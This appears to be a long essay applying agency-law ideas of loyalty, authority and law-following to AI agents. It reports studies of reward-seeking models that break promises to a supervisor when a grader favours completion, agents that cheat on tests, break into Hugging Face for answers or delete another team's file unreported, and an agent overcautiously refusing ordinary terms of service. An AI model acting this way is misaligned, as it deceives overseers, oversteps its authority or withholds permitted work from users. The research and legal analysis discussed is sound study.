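Riedl and Desai, a computer scientist and a lawyer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describe a broad duty of loyalty, under which all the agent's acts within the relationship must be for the principal's benefit and the agent should put the principal's interests ahead of its own. They add that "the principal's authority never supersedes the law". Together, these rules amount to a duty to get the principal as much as the law allows.

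On this reading, an agent may not fix prices or defraud suppliers, however profitable that would be, but it may charge a desperate competitor double for chocolate bars, roughly as Opus 4.6 did. Driving a hard bargain is usually lawful. The agent also has no reason to stop making money when the owner has enough.

Taken literally, a duty to maximise is too demanding. Opus 4.8 priced its cola far above its competitors' and left its machine mostly empty, but nobody would call that disloyal. It resembles Millett's loyal but incompetent servant. A duty to act *only* for the principal's benefit is weaker than a duty to obtain every possible benefit. An agent who makes £6,000 when a better one would have made £9,000 can satisfy the weaker duty if she keeps nothing for herself and favours no one else.

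Their examples fit the weaker duty better, and they separate excess from disloyalty much as the narrow reading does. A person with permission to spend $100 on a courier spends $150, and may have to pay the extra $50 because he exceeded his authority. Another person is disloyal because he buys goods for $9,000, bills his principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. Riedl and Desai sort AI agents' failures in the same way. They call it an "errant tool problem" that a shopping agent paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, and a loyalty problem that the other agent chose the $450 item to please its company.

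In Riedl and Desai's account, the legal limit on an agent's zeal also comes from the limits of the principal's authority. A shop owner cannot authorise fraud, so her agent cannot have permission to commit it. This is close to Wendel's argument about the start-up's lawyer, and it explains the ban on invented quotes without treating them as a betrayal of the owner. Riedl and Desai also repeat a comment in the Restatement that the duty of loyalty makes it unnecessary to spell out everything an agent may and may not do. They explain that the duty directs the agent to the principal's benefit and away from its own. On that explanation, loyalty settles whom the agent should serve when its instructions are incomplete, but not how hard it should pursue the principal's benefit, although the comment alone might suggest that loyalty also settles which means the agent may use.

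### Adopting the owner's ends

In *The Fiduciary Obligation as the Adoption of Ends* (2008), the American law professor Arthur Laby argues that a fiduciary is distinctive because she adopts the principal's ends, meaning his goals, as her own. A builder can put up a warehouse without caring whether the importer prospers, but the property agent is supposed to make the importer's goal hers. If an AI agent made its owner's profit its own goal, Laby's theory might seem to let it use whatever worked.

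Laby takes the idea of adopting ends from Kant, and Kant gives two reasons to doubt that expectation. First, he held that we should make other people's ends our own only if those ends are not immoral. Second, he said that a rational person who wills an end also wills the means indispensably necessary to it, which does not cover means that are merely useful. Ignoring refunds was not necessary for winning, since GPT-5.6 Sol paid its customers' refunds and beat Opus 5, which hardly paid any.

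This second reason is weaker than it looks, because some goals really can't be reached without crime. An honest agent might have no way of turning £500 into £50,000 in a year. A simpler argument is that an agent can hardly have more freedom than the person whose goal it adopts. A woman who runs a vending machine for her own profit may not defraud her suppliers, and nobody thinks that wanting the money gives her permission. Adopting her goal gives her agent a reason to pursue profit, but the limits that applied to her still apply.

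Those limits come from the law and from what we owe other people, which fits the narrow reading. Laby's theory fits it less well when an agent harms the principal, because a principal has many ends at once. The importer wants a profitable vending machine, but it also wants suppliers who will still deal with it next year, staff who trust the machine, and no legal disputes. An agent that keeps goods without paying for them has adopted the first of these ends and dropped the rest. Similarly, the property agent who spent £45,000 on investigators to save £10,000 pursued a lower price but ignored the importer's broader wish not to waste money. On this view, both agents failed to adopt the principal's ends, as a fiduciary undertakes to do.

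A defender of the narrow reading can accept that but deny that the failure is disloyalty. Laby's theory covers the whole fiduciary obligation, which for him includes care as well as loyalty. In an earlier article, from 2004, he described loyalty as mainly a negative duty not to exploit the principal, and care as the positive duty to promote the principal's ends. An agent that pursues one end at the expense of the others promotes the principal's ends badly but does not exploit the principal. If the owner has no other ends and is willing to cheat suppliers, neither duty would stop the agent, and the suppliers would have to rely on their own rights.

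An owner can also include her other goals in the instructions. When Andon Labs moved to real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, it told the agents to make a profit but forbade unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results, published in December. Three of the newest models each started five businesses, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card per business, and all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent little on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service.

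## The reward-seeking experiment: whether an AI agent serves its grader

An agent that cheats suppliers on Vending-Bench may be trying to enrich its user or to raise its score. If it is trying to raise its score, it is serving something other than its user, and its excess starts to look like a conflict of interest. This is the best objection to treating such behaviour as mere zeal. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, published an experiment designed to distinguish the two motives.

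### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader is often a program, such as one that runs tests on the model's code. A reward-seeking model aims for a high score. Such a model behaves just like one trying to help users, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

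An agent that serves its user and one that serves its grader behave differently when the user and the grader disagree. Researchers asked a late version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Hints in a prompt are an unreliable test, though, because models often suspect a trick. GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and sided with the user. Another model also sided with the users, but because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

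In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what an AI model believed by training copies of it on thousands of fake memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learned, for example, that OpenAI's grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents never described how an AI model responded to these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate.

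The researchers then compared the two copies:

gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader wants them and users do not) − (rate when users want them and the grader does not)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, one that always follows users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. The opposing party is necessary because, in early trials, a model that learned one party's preferences tended to act as if the others shared them.

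The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives results for four versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run, all without safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation. The gaps changed comparatively little when the researchers set those three against one another, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everybody. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short programming problems and on a task that involved a promise to a supervisor, but smaller and less certain on a set of practical programming exercises and on coding tasks combined with a moral dilemma.

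### A promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks are trivial, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it could not finish its task without the tool. Some copies had learned that the grader wanted the task finished at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the opposite. They broke the promise at these rates:

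| Version of o3 | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

The copies with the 9 per cent rate believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished, yet they mostly kept their word, apparently because they thought the grader would reward it. A reward-seeking agent can therefore behave very well as long as it expects someone to grade its good behaviour. The 87 per cent rate was close to the late version's rate before it read any of the fake documents. Learning that the grader wanted completion changed little, presumably because the model already acted as if it did.

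To check their method, the researchers tried it on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the cheating more deeply.

Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and that the fake documents may have changed the copies in unintended ways. The versions they tested had not yet gone through safety training. On 4 December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear,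 which may mean that Olmo is not a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues had already warned that a null result on a new model might only reflect badly tuned documents.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about loyalty, because the promise test set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, not against a user. The tests involving users were about matters such as quotation marks, and "users" meant programmers in general. The experiment gives good evidence that these versions of o3 cared about the grader in some functional sense, but no user lost anything for which a court would award compensation.

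### Why training might spread the habit

Training can strengthen a habit that nobody meant to reward. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at various tasks, and in 20 of them it tries to guess what the grader wants. Of those 20, 15 succeed, against 40 of the other 80. If training only copied the successful attempts, guessing would rise from 20 per cent of attempts to 27 per cent (15 of 55). *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a very simple artificial learner and uses the Price equation, which biologists devised to describe how traits spread through a population. A trait that played no part in the reward became more common if it tended to accompany good actions and rarer if it tended to accompany bad ones. Training could not change a trait that no attempt displayed to begin with.

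Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a mathematical framework for such changes. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking. Working out what the grader will reward helps on almost every task, while a trick for passing one kind of test helps only on that kind and gets little practice in varied training. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the training was diverse enough.

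This is a reason to expect more reward-seeking as developers train on more kinds of work, but it cannot explain why an agent overspent in a particular case. Doing what the user meant also works across many tasks, at least where graders judge accurately, so varied training might encourage sincere service as well. Reward-seeking has the clearest advantage where graders make mistakes.

### What cheating rates leave open

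The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

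A buyer can learn a good deal from these figures about which agent to trust with a task, but not why an agent cheats. Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect as cheating, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. That looks more like what happened to Summer Yue's inbox than like an attempt to win a grader's approval, although it could be either.

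A low cheating rate is ambiguous too, because a reward-seeker that expects someone to check has a reason not to cheat. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can cheat without being a reward-seeker. It may have learned one narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, and repeat it without considering a grader.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents and found that agents which rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When that cheat was labelled "accepted", 94 per cent copied it. An agent's cheating rate may therefore depend heavily on what it sees its teammates do, which makes the rate poor evidence of any settled motive.

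Reports from users fit the zeal explanation better. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 43.4 per cent as overeagerness and only 6.0 per cent as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, though, and a user who finds that an agent has rewritten half her program can see that it did too much but can't tell what it was aiming for.

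The motive is no clearer in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models were looking for answers to a test. Passing the test was their assigned task, so their behavior would have looked the same whether they were trying to serve the task or the grader.

### Whose interest is a grader's approval?

Suppose the furniture importer tells an AI agent to find a warehouse and check the roof. The agent has learned that graders score reports higher when every item is completed, so it writes "roof sound" without opening the survey. The importer buys the building and has to spend £70,000 on a new roof. On the narrow reading of loyalty, the agent's fault resembles disloyalty only if the grader's approval was a rival interest, which would have to belong to somebody.

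The competing interest might belong to the developer, which chose the grader and also has commercial interests. Similarly, if a call centre counts closed complaints, its staff will close some of them too early, and a customer could fairly say that they were serving the company's targets and not her. But the promise test raises a problem for this answer, because the late version of o3 followed the grader against what it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted, and so was hardly serving the developer.

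The answer works better when the grader rewards something that makes the developer money. If a travel company trains its booking agent with a grader that gives extra marks for partners' hotels, the agent may favour those hotels without being told to, and the company collects the commissions. The rival interest is plainly the company's, and training is only how it comes to affect the user. A court would have no reason to treat the company more leniently than one that had put the same preference in a written instruction.

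Alternatively, the interest might be the model's own. Some AI safety researchers write about reward-seeking in roughly these terms. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode, and argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers satisfy such wants when doing so takes few resources, so that a model has less to gain by working against its developers. A model that its developer can win over this way does sound like an employee who can be bribed.

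Højmark and colleagues measured how far behaviour follows beliefs about the grader, which does not establish that a model wants approval for its own sake. Their definition also covers a model that seeks approval to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification, and the test cannot tell the two apart. Even if a model did want approval, a court could do little about it. Software owns nothing, so it has no profit to hand over, and a court could not transfer approval to the importer. Human agents want approval too, and a junior solicitor who hopes for a good appraisal does not breach the duty of loyalty by wanting to please whoever assesses the work.

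The remaining possibility is that the false report is simply a defect, with nobody's interest involved. *Trait Hitchhiking* makes this plausible, since a habit can spread through training without anybody choosing or rewarding it. Kolt's point that software may fail its user without any self-interest is consistent with this too. The importer's complaint would then be that somebody built, tested or supplied the agent carelessly. That complaint suits its loss, because it wants £70,000 for the roof and there is no secret profit to claim.

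But reward-seeking is an unusual defect, because it pushes the agent towards whatever looks good to an assessor. The agent will therefore tend to make errors where the user is least likely to notice them. The report on the roof fits both Lord Eldon's worry about betrayals that no court could uncover and Valsan's worry about influences on judgement that nobody can measure.

Still, a defect can cause errors in one direction without being disloyal. A butcher's scale that always reads heavy is merely defective, but the butcher profits from the error, and if he knows about it and keeps using the scale, he is cheating his customers. The same distinction seems right for AI agents. A trained disposition is not itself a rival interest, but it can serve one if a person or company that owes the user loyalty stands to gain from the direction in which the agent errs. On present evidence, most reward-seeking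 is a defect, while the case of the booking agent with the biased grader is a conflict of interest.

### A rule that does not ask about motive

The no-conflict rule can draw that line without anyone having to find out what a model was trying to do. Lord Upjohn's test in *Boardman* depends on outward facts, which here include the travel company's commissions and its choice of grader. If the company owed its users loyalty, it would have to disclose both and get consent, or give up the commissions. The user would not have to prove that the grader had influenced her booking, and proof that the agent had sincerely preferred the hotel would not be a defence.

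If a statute instead forbade AI agents to *intentionally* prefer someone else's interests to the user's, a court applying it would have to settle the question that the experiment only begins to answer. The researchers needed access to the model itself and 36 retrained copies of each version to detect a tendency in o3's coding style. Their result concerned averages over many runs, while a lawsuit would be about one booking. The model's written reasoning might help, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and that what it writes often doesn't match what it does. The same record would support both the company's claim that the agent was overzealous and the user's claim that it was chasing reward.

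Rules about intention work fairly well for people because courts can examine evidence of what they intended. Don Blankenship wrote memos, and the directors of Millers testified before a judge who could disbelieve them. A model can also explain its reasons, but a reward-seeking model may give the explanation it predicts an assessor will like.

Because the no-conflict rule ignores motive, it does not apply where the agent has no rival interest, so it would not help the importer with its roof. One could try to fix this by treating every grader's approval as a rival interest, but then every agent trained by reinforcement learning would have a permanent conflict. A provider could not resolve that conflict by stepping aside in favour of an untrained agent. It could not easily get informed consent either, since a warning that "this model may favour its grader" would be no more informative to the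 importer than an engagement letter in which the agent reserves the right to act despite any conflict.

A narrower and more promising extension would forbid a provider that has accepted a duty of loyalty from training its agent with a grader that rewards gains to the provider or its partners, unless the user gives informed consent. Like the rule in *Keech v Sandford*, this would ban an arrangement because of the temptation it creates, even if it had corrupted nothing in the particular case. Højmark and colleagues think their method could measure dispositions other than reward-seeking, so a regulator might use it to look for agents that favour a provider's partners. But a test that found no such favouritism would not excuse the provider, just as Boardman was held liable although he had acted honestly.

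## Microsoft's draft code: limiting what an AI agent may do for its user

A ban on graders that favour the provider would not stop an agent from overspending or breaking the law purely for its user's benefit. If loyalty does not forbid such conduct either, some other rule must. AI companies have begun to write such rules for their own models, and Microsoft published an unusually blunt one in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must fail a task that it can finish only by working around the rules.

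### Failing the task

The rule comes from Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft the company released for public consultation. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

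The code applies to very little for now. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) notes that it covers the models Microsoft builds in-house, so it offers no assurance about other developers' models. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company wants the code to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

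The rule is easy to apply to the warehouse. If the only suitable building costs £530,000, the property agent has to tell the importer that she found nothing for £500,000. Nobody needs to know whether she had a rival interest or whether the building was a bargain. It is a rule of obedience, close to section 8.09 of the Restatement. OpenAI's test agents did what it forbids when they broke into Hugging Face to find the answers.

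A user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million has given it a target but hardly any rules to work around.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company's announcement, *Claude new constitution*, calls the document the final authority on how Claude should behave, so any other training or instruction should fit both its letter and its spirit. *Claude's Constitution* says the model should act as a conscientious professional would, which includes staying within what it has been asked and authorized to do, obeying relevant laws, and not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. If Claude can't see how to do a task as specified, it should report that instead of subverting a safeguard, which is nearly the same as Microsoft's rule.

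To limit side effects, Claude should be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is usually when asking a human is most worth the delay. It should also not seek power in unauthorised ways. Authorisation here takes more than the user's approval, because Anthropic also counts itself and the businesses that build on Claude among the model's principals. Anthropic admits that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document.

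OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The October 2025 edition tells models to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into one of several categories that call for refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025). For long tasks, the user and the model should share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents have to fill in details that users leave out while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

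The Model Spec also forbids a model from pursuing its own objectives, such as accumulating data, credentials or computing power. Under the same rule, OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't help the user. This part of the Spec resembles the no-conflict rule, and OpenAI keeps it separate from its rules on scope and side effects.

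Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's rule on resources would stop an agent from making a lot of money for a user who asked for it. OpenAI's rule covers resources that a model gathers for their own sake, and Anthropic's covers unauthorised power. Anthropic's constitution also restricts helping people to take power illegitimately, but making $1 million from online retail falls far short of that.

### Necessary or incidental

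Agency law has an older rule for situations an agent's instructions don't cover. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, an agent may do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and also what is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Lawyers call the unstated part implied authority. Like the rest of an agent's authority, it depends on what she reasonably understands the principal to want.

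The requirement of a reasonable understanding limits what an agent may treat as "necessary" to an ambitious goal. Hardly anyone can multiply money by ten in a few months through honest trading, so without this requirement almost any trick could seem necessary. Most people who set an ambitious target would rather miss it than commit fraud, and an agent that treats fraud as incidental has misread its instructions. Implied authority, like Microsoft's draft code, therefore requires the agent to accept that it will sometimes fall short.

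Kolt adds that an agent must sometimes ask the principal what to do. He suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, because uncertain agents are more likely to check. But answering takes the user's time, and a user who has to answer forty questions a day is still making many of the decisions that the agent was supposed to handle.

According to Kolt, the law also normally lets an agent appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. Human agents rarely have much reason to test this limit, but software can start a copy of itself in seconds or pay a stranger online to do a job. Without the limit, an AI agent could delegate work that its own instructions forbid.

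### Five steps towards $1 million

Kolt took the retail example from Suleyman, who proposed it in 2023 as a test of what AI can do, three years before presenting Microsoft's code. The user wants the agent to make $1 million on a retail platform "with just a $100,000 investment". Suppose the agent decides to sell desk lamps.

**Opening a seller account.** Nobody can sell on the platform without an account, so the agent has implied authority to open one in the user's name and accept the ordinary terms, and nothing forbids it. Opening nine more under invented names would be different, because the platform could close them all and ban the user permanently.

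The agent finds a lender willing to lend $400,000 to buy stock for the shop. The loan is lawful and might be sensible, but the user said "just" $100,000, which most people would take as the most he was prepared to lose. Courts have traditionally been slow to infer a power to borrow. The agent therefore has no authority to take the loan, though it can probably accept thirty days' credit from a lamp supplier as incidental to running a shop. If the user had permitted borrowing, the duty of care would govern how much the agent borrowed and at what rate.

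A Federal Trade Commission rule has banned buying fake reviews in America since October 2024. The agent also lacks authority to buy them, because it can't reasonably suppose that a user who never mentioned reviews wants to risk a fine. If the user says, "Everyone does it, go ahead," that removes the objection based on his wishes, but the ban still applies.

Whether an agent may take a rival's data depends largely on the method. Anyone may look up a competitor's prices, but guessing a password to read its sales records is a crime. The law is less settled on automated copying of public pages against a website's terms. Proportion matters too, because a person might check a rival's prices twice a day, while an agent could check them every second and slow the site down for its customers.

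**Lobbying a regulator.** The agent notices that a stricter safety standard would force the rival's lamps off the market, and it drafts a letter to the product safety regulator. An honest letter is lawful, and Americans have a constitutional right to petition their government. But a user who asked for retail profits would expect to be consulted before the agent took a political position in his name, so the agent has no authority to send the letter without asking him. The proper purpose rule, which the directors in *Hogg v Cramphorn* broke, also counts against sending it from an email account that the user provided for dealing with suppliers.

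The user's approval changes some of these results and leaves others alone:

| Step | The user has said nothing | The user has approved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open a seller account | Allowed | Allowed |
| Borrow $400,000 | Authority stops it | Allowed, if the agent takes care over the terms |
| Buy fake reviews | Authority and the law stop it | The law stops it |
| Break into a rival's sales records | Authority and the law stop it | The law stops it |
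| Write honestly to a regulator | Authority stops it | Allowed, however many letters the agent writes |

The table does not include the no-conflict rule. That rule would matter if the agent's provider took a commission from the lender, but only the user gains from any of the five steps.

### The loyal henchman

For the reviews and the sales records, then, the outcome depends on whether the agent obeys the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should build agents to obey the law even when their principals would prefer otherwise. They call an agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit according to his instructions. A loyal agent may refuse to break the law, or it may be, in their term, an AI henchman, which breaks the law whenever that serves its principal. A henchman still obeys many laws, but only out of prudence,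 like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit.

A henchman is perfectly loyal in this sense. This agrees with the narrow reading but conflicts with Delaware's rule in *Massey* on knowing law-breaking. O'Keefe and colleagues need a separate duty to obey the law because their idea of loyalty does not include one.

They fear that AI henchmen would make better accomplices than people. Software will not testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and the principal may be able to erase its memory. It might also conceal its crimes from the principal, who could then deny knowing about them. They quote Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, who observed that people who delegate wrongdoing seldom order it outright. Such people name the outcome they want, such as "Make $1 million", and ignore how it is achieved.

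Human agents have always had their own reasons to refuse illegal instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that agency law developed on the assumption that agents must obey the law themselves and answer for it if they don't. A marketing assistant who buys fake reviews for her employer may be held personally responsible, which gives her a reason to refuse that is lost if software replaces her.

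The proposal would restore it by imposing legal duties directly on AI agents. This would not make them legal persons, because an AI agent could have duties without rights, just as small children have many rights but few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues call an entity with duties and no rights a legal actor. They acknowledge that the law once put enslaved people in this position, and they reject that history as a model. They would impose the duties because an entity that can read laws and reason about them can adjust its conduct to comply.

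Earlier writers doubted this because they assumed that programmers would have to translate each statute into code, but language models can read the statute itself. On a 2023 benchmark, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, though it recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. Models have improved a lot since then.

O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. They don't insist that agents obey every law, though their title might suggest they do, and they are open to letting an agent run some legal risk. Their case is strongest for agents that do government work, where official immunity often blocks lawsuits. They would require anyone deploying such an agent to show first that it follows the law. They are unsure whether the law should require as much for other agents,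 such as one that sells lamps.

### Objections to law-following AI

A reader raised an early objection in the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, the forum post in which O'Keefe introduced the idea. The reader argued that an AI that follows human preferences will obey an obviously good law anyway, so a separate duty adds nothing. O'Keefe replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that simply pursue their objectives. The reply is good when the agent works for one user, because that user's preferences may well include fake reviews and his rival's preferences don't count.

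Many laws also depend on a state of mind. Fraud requires intent, for example, and it is controversial whether software can intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues think courts could avoid settling this, for instance by asking what they would infer about a person who had done the same things. If an agent had paid for 300 reviews by people who never bought a lamp, a judge could draw that inference without deciding whether software can have intentions. Hidden motives are therefore less of a problem for the proposal than for a duty of loyalty that depends on whom an agent meant to favour.

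In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds the legal half of the proposal quite practical. Spanish law recognises "entities without legal personhood", such as investment funds, which hold separate assets and can be fined in their own name. British authorised unit trusts are similar. She suggests that an AI agent could also have a ring-fenced fund, perhaps a reserve of prepaid computing time. That would partly answer the complaint that software has nothing to pay a judgment with.

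She is much more doubtful about the engineering. She argues that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason why obedience to law should be easier to train than good values. A capable model might obey the law during testing and break it later. An agent trained on the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one trained on its spirit must judge what each law is for, which brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

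The point about performance is serious, but it applies to every rule a developer might train into a model, including loyalty and Microsoft's rule. It is more a reason to keep monitoring agents after release, as Hernandez Delgado recommends, than to drop the duty. Her point about letter and spirit is harder to answer in general, but it matters less for the core laws that O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind, since nobody needs a theory of values to see that breaking into a competitor's database is illegal.

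Another difficulty is that laws are written with human limits in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. An agent could obey every existing law and still do damage that no legislator thought worth forbidding. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records a meeting of more than forty scholars about the research still needed on law-following AI, and does not try to state a consensus.

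### When the user approves of the excess

Suppose the agent borrows the $400,000 without permission, the lamps sell and the user becomes a millionaire. He learns about the loan and gladly keeps the money. Under the Restatement, he has very likely ratified the loan even if he never learned its terms, because a person who approves knowing that he lacks the details takes the risk. A user who prefers not to ask how the agent made the money would therefore find it hard to object later.

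A principal can also grant authority in advance and as broadly as he likes, whereas he can excuse disloyalty only by specific, informed consent. A provider could offer a setting called "act without asking", and a hurried user might switch it on in the first minute. Courts would probably not read that as permission to commit crimes, but it could well cover the loan and the letters to the regulator.

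The limits on an agent's authority protect the user, who can remove them. This is proper where only the user's own money is at stake. But the limits may also disappear just when other people need them, since a user has the least reason to object when the agent's excesses make him rich.

A user's approval does not cancel the rights of outsiders such as the plaintiff in *Limpus*, and it can make the user's position worse. If the agent stole a rival's sales records and the user ratified the theft, the rival could sue the user as though he had ordered it.

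The regulator has no such right. If the user approves the lobbying, the agent could send a new, truthful, sixty-page submission every morning. Officials would have to read each one, delaying other people's business. No human lobbyist would have done this for a lamp shop, because the writing would have cost more than the lamps were worth. The law never needed to limit this kind of excess because the expense did, but an AI agent removes most of that expense.

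Kolt responds by questioning "single-minded loyalty" itself. An agent devoted to one user might run an online shop that discriminates unfairly on price or buys products that badly damage the environment. He wants developers to build agents that promote a wider range of interests and values. But an agent entitled to weigh society's interests against its user's always has an excuse for letting the user down, a problem that Gold identified for human fiduciaries. Kolt himself asks whether developers might also expect agents to serve their commercial interests, and a provider could easily present its own preferences as society's.

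Fixed duties to outsiders carry less of this risk. The agent can refuse to steal from a rival without weighing the rival's interests against its user's. It still serves the user by every other means, and the user cannot waive the duty because it is not owed to him. Anthropic's rule against harming or deceiving third parties is a duty of this kind, but a deceived party can't sue for a breach of Anthropic's constitution, and the company can rewrite it. Putting human control first would not be enough by itself either, because a user who approves fake reviews is still a human in control.

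### Rules that an agent can apply

Legislators would need a new rule to cover the daily submissions to the regulator. A limit on how many submissions one person may file in a month, whoever or whatever writes them, would be better than a general ban on disproportionate service. The limit is cruder but much easier to follow. Judges can apply standards like "reasonable" because they spend several days looking back at one case with all the evidence. An agent has to decide beforehand, perhaps thousands of times an hour, and two sensible people could disagree about whether the tenth submission is too many.

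Numerical limits also work well for protecting users. A user can cap spending at $100,000, forbid loans over $10,000 without approval and require confirmation before the agent deletes anything. But an agent can obey a limit and still defeat its purpose, for example by making forty loans of $9,900, a total of $396,000, without asking for approval. Microsoft's rule is most useful here, because splitting a loan to avoid asking for approval clearly works around the limit, even though each loan complies with it.

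These restrictions can make agents less useful. In Andon Labs' test with real money, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service, which an agent must do to open the seller account. Greenwood's small model was overcautious too, so developers who penalise excess in training also need to penalise needless refusals.

Even a well-judged limit makes an agent less profitable for some users. O'Keefe and colleagues describe every built-in legal constraint as a tax on the principal's goals, and they expect a healthy demand for henchmen, agents without such constraints, if anyone is allowed to sell them. Most customers would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously hurt someone, but many might not mind if it bought a few reviews. Microsoft's code applies only to Microsoft's models. A lamp seller who finds them too restrictive can switch to a competitor's agent that has fewer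 limits, unless the law holds both to the same ones.
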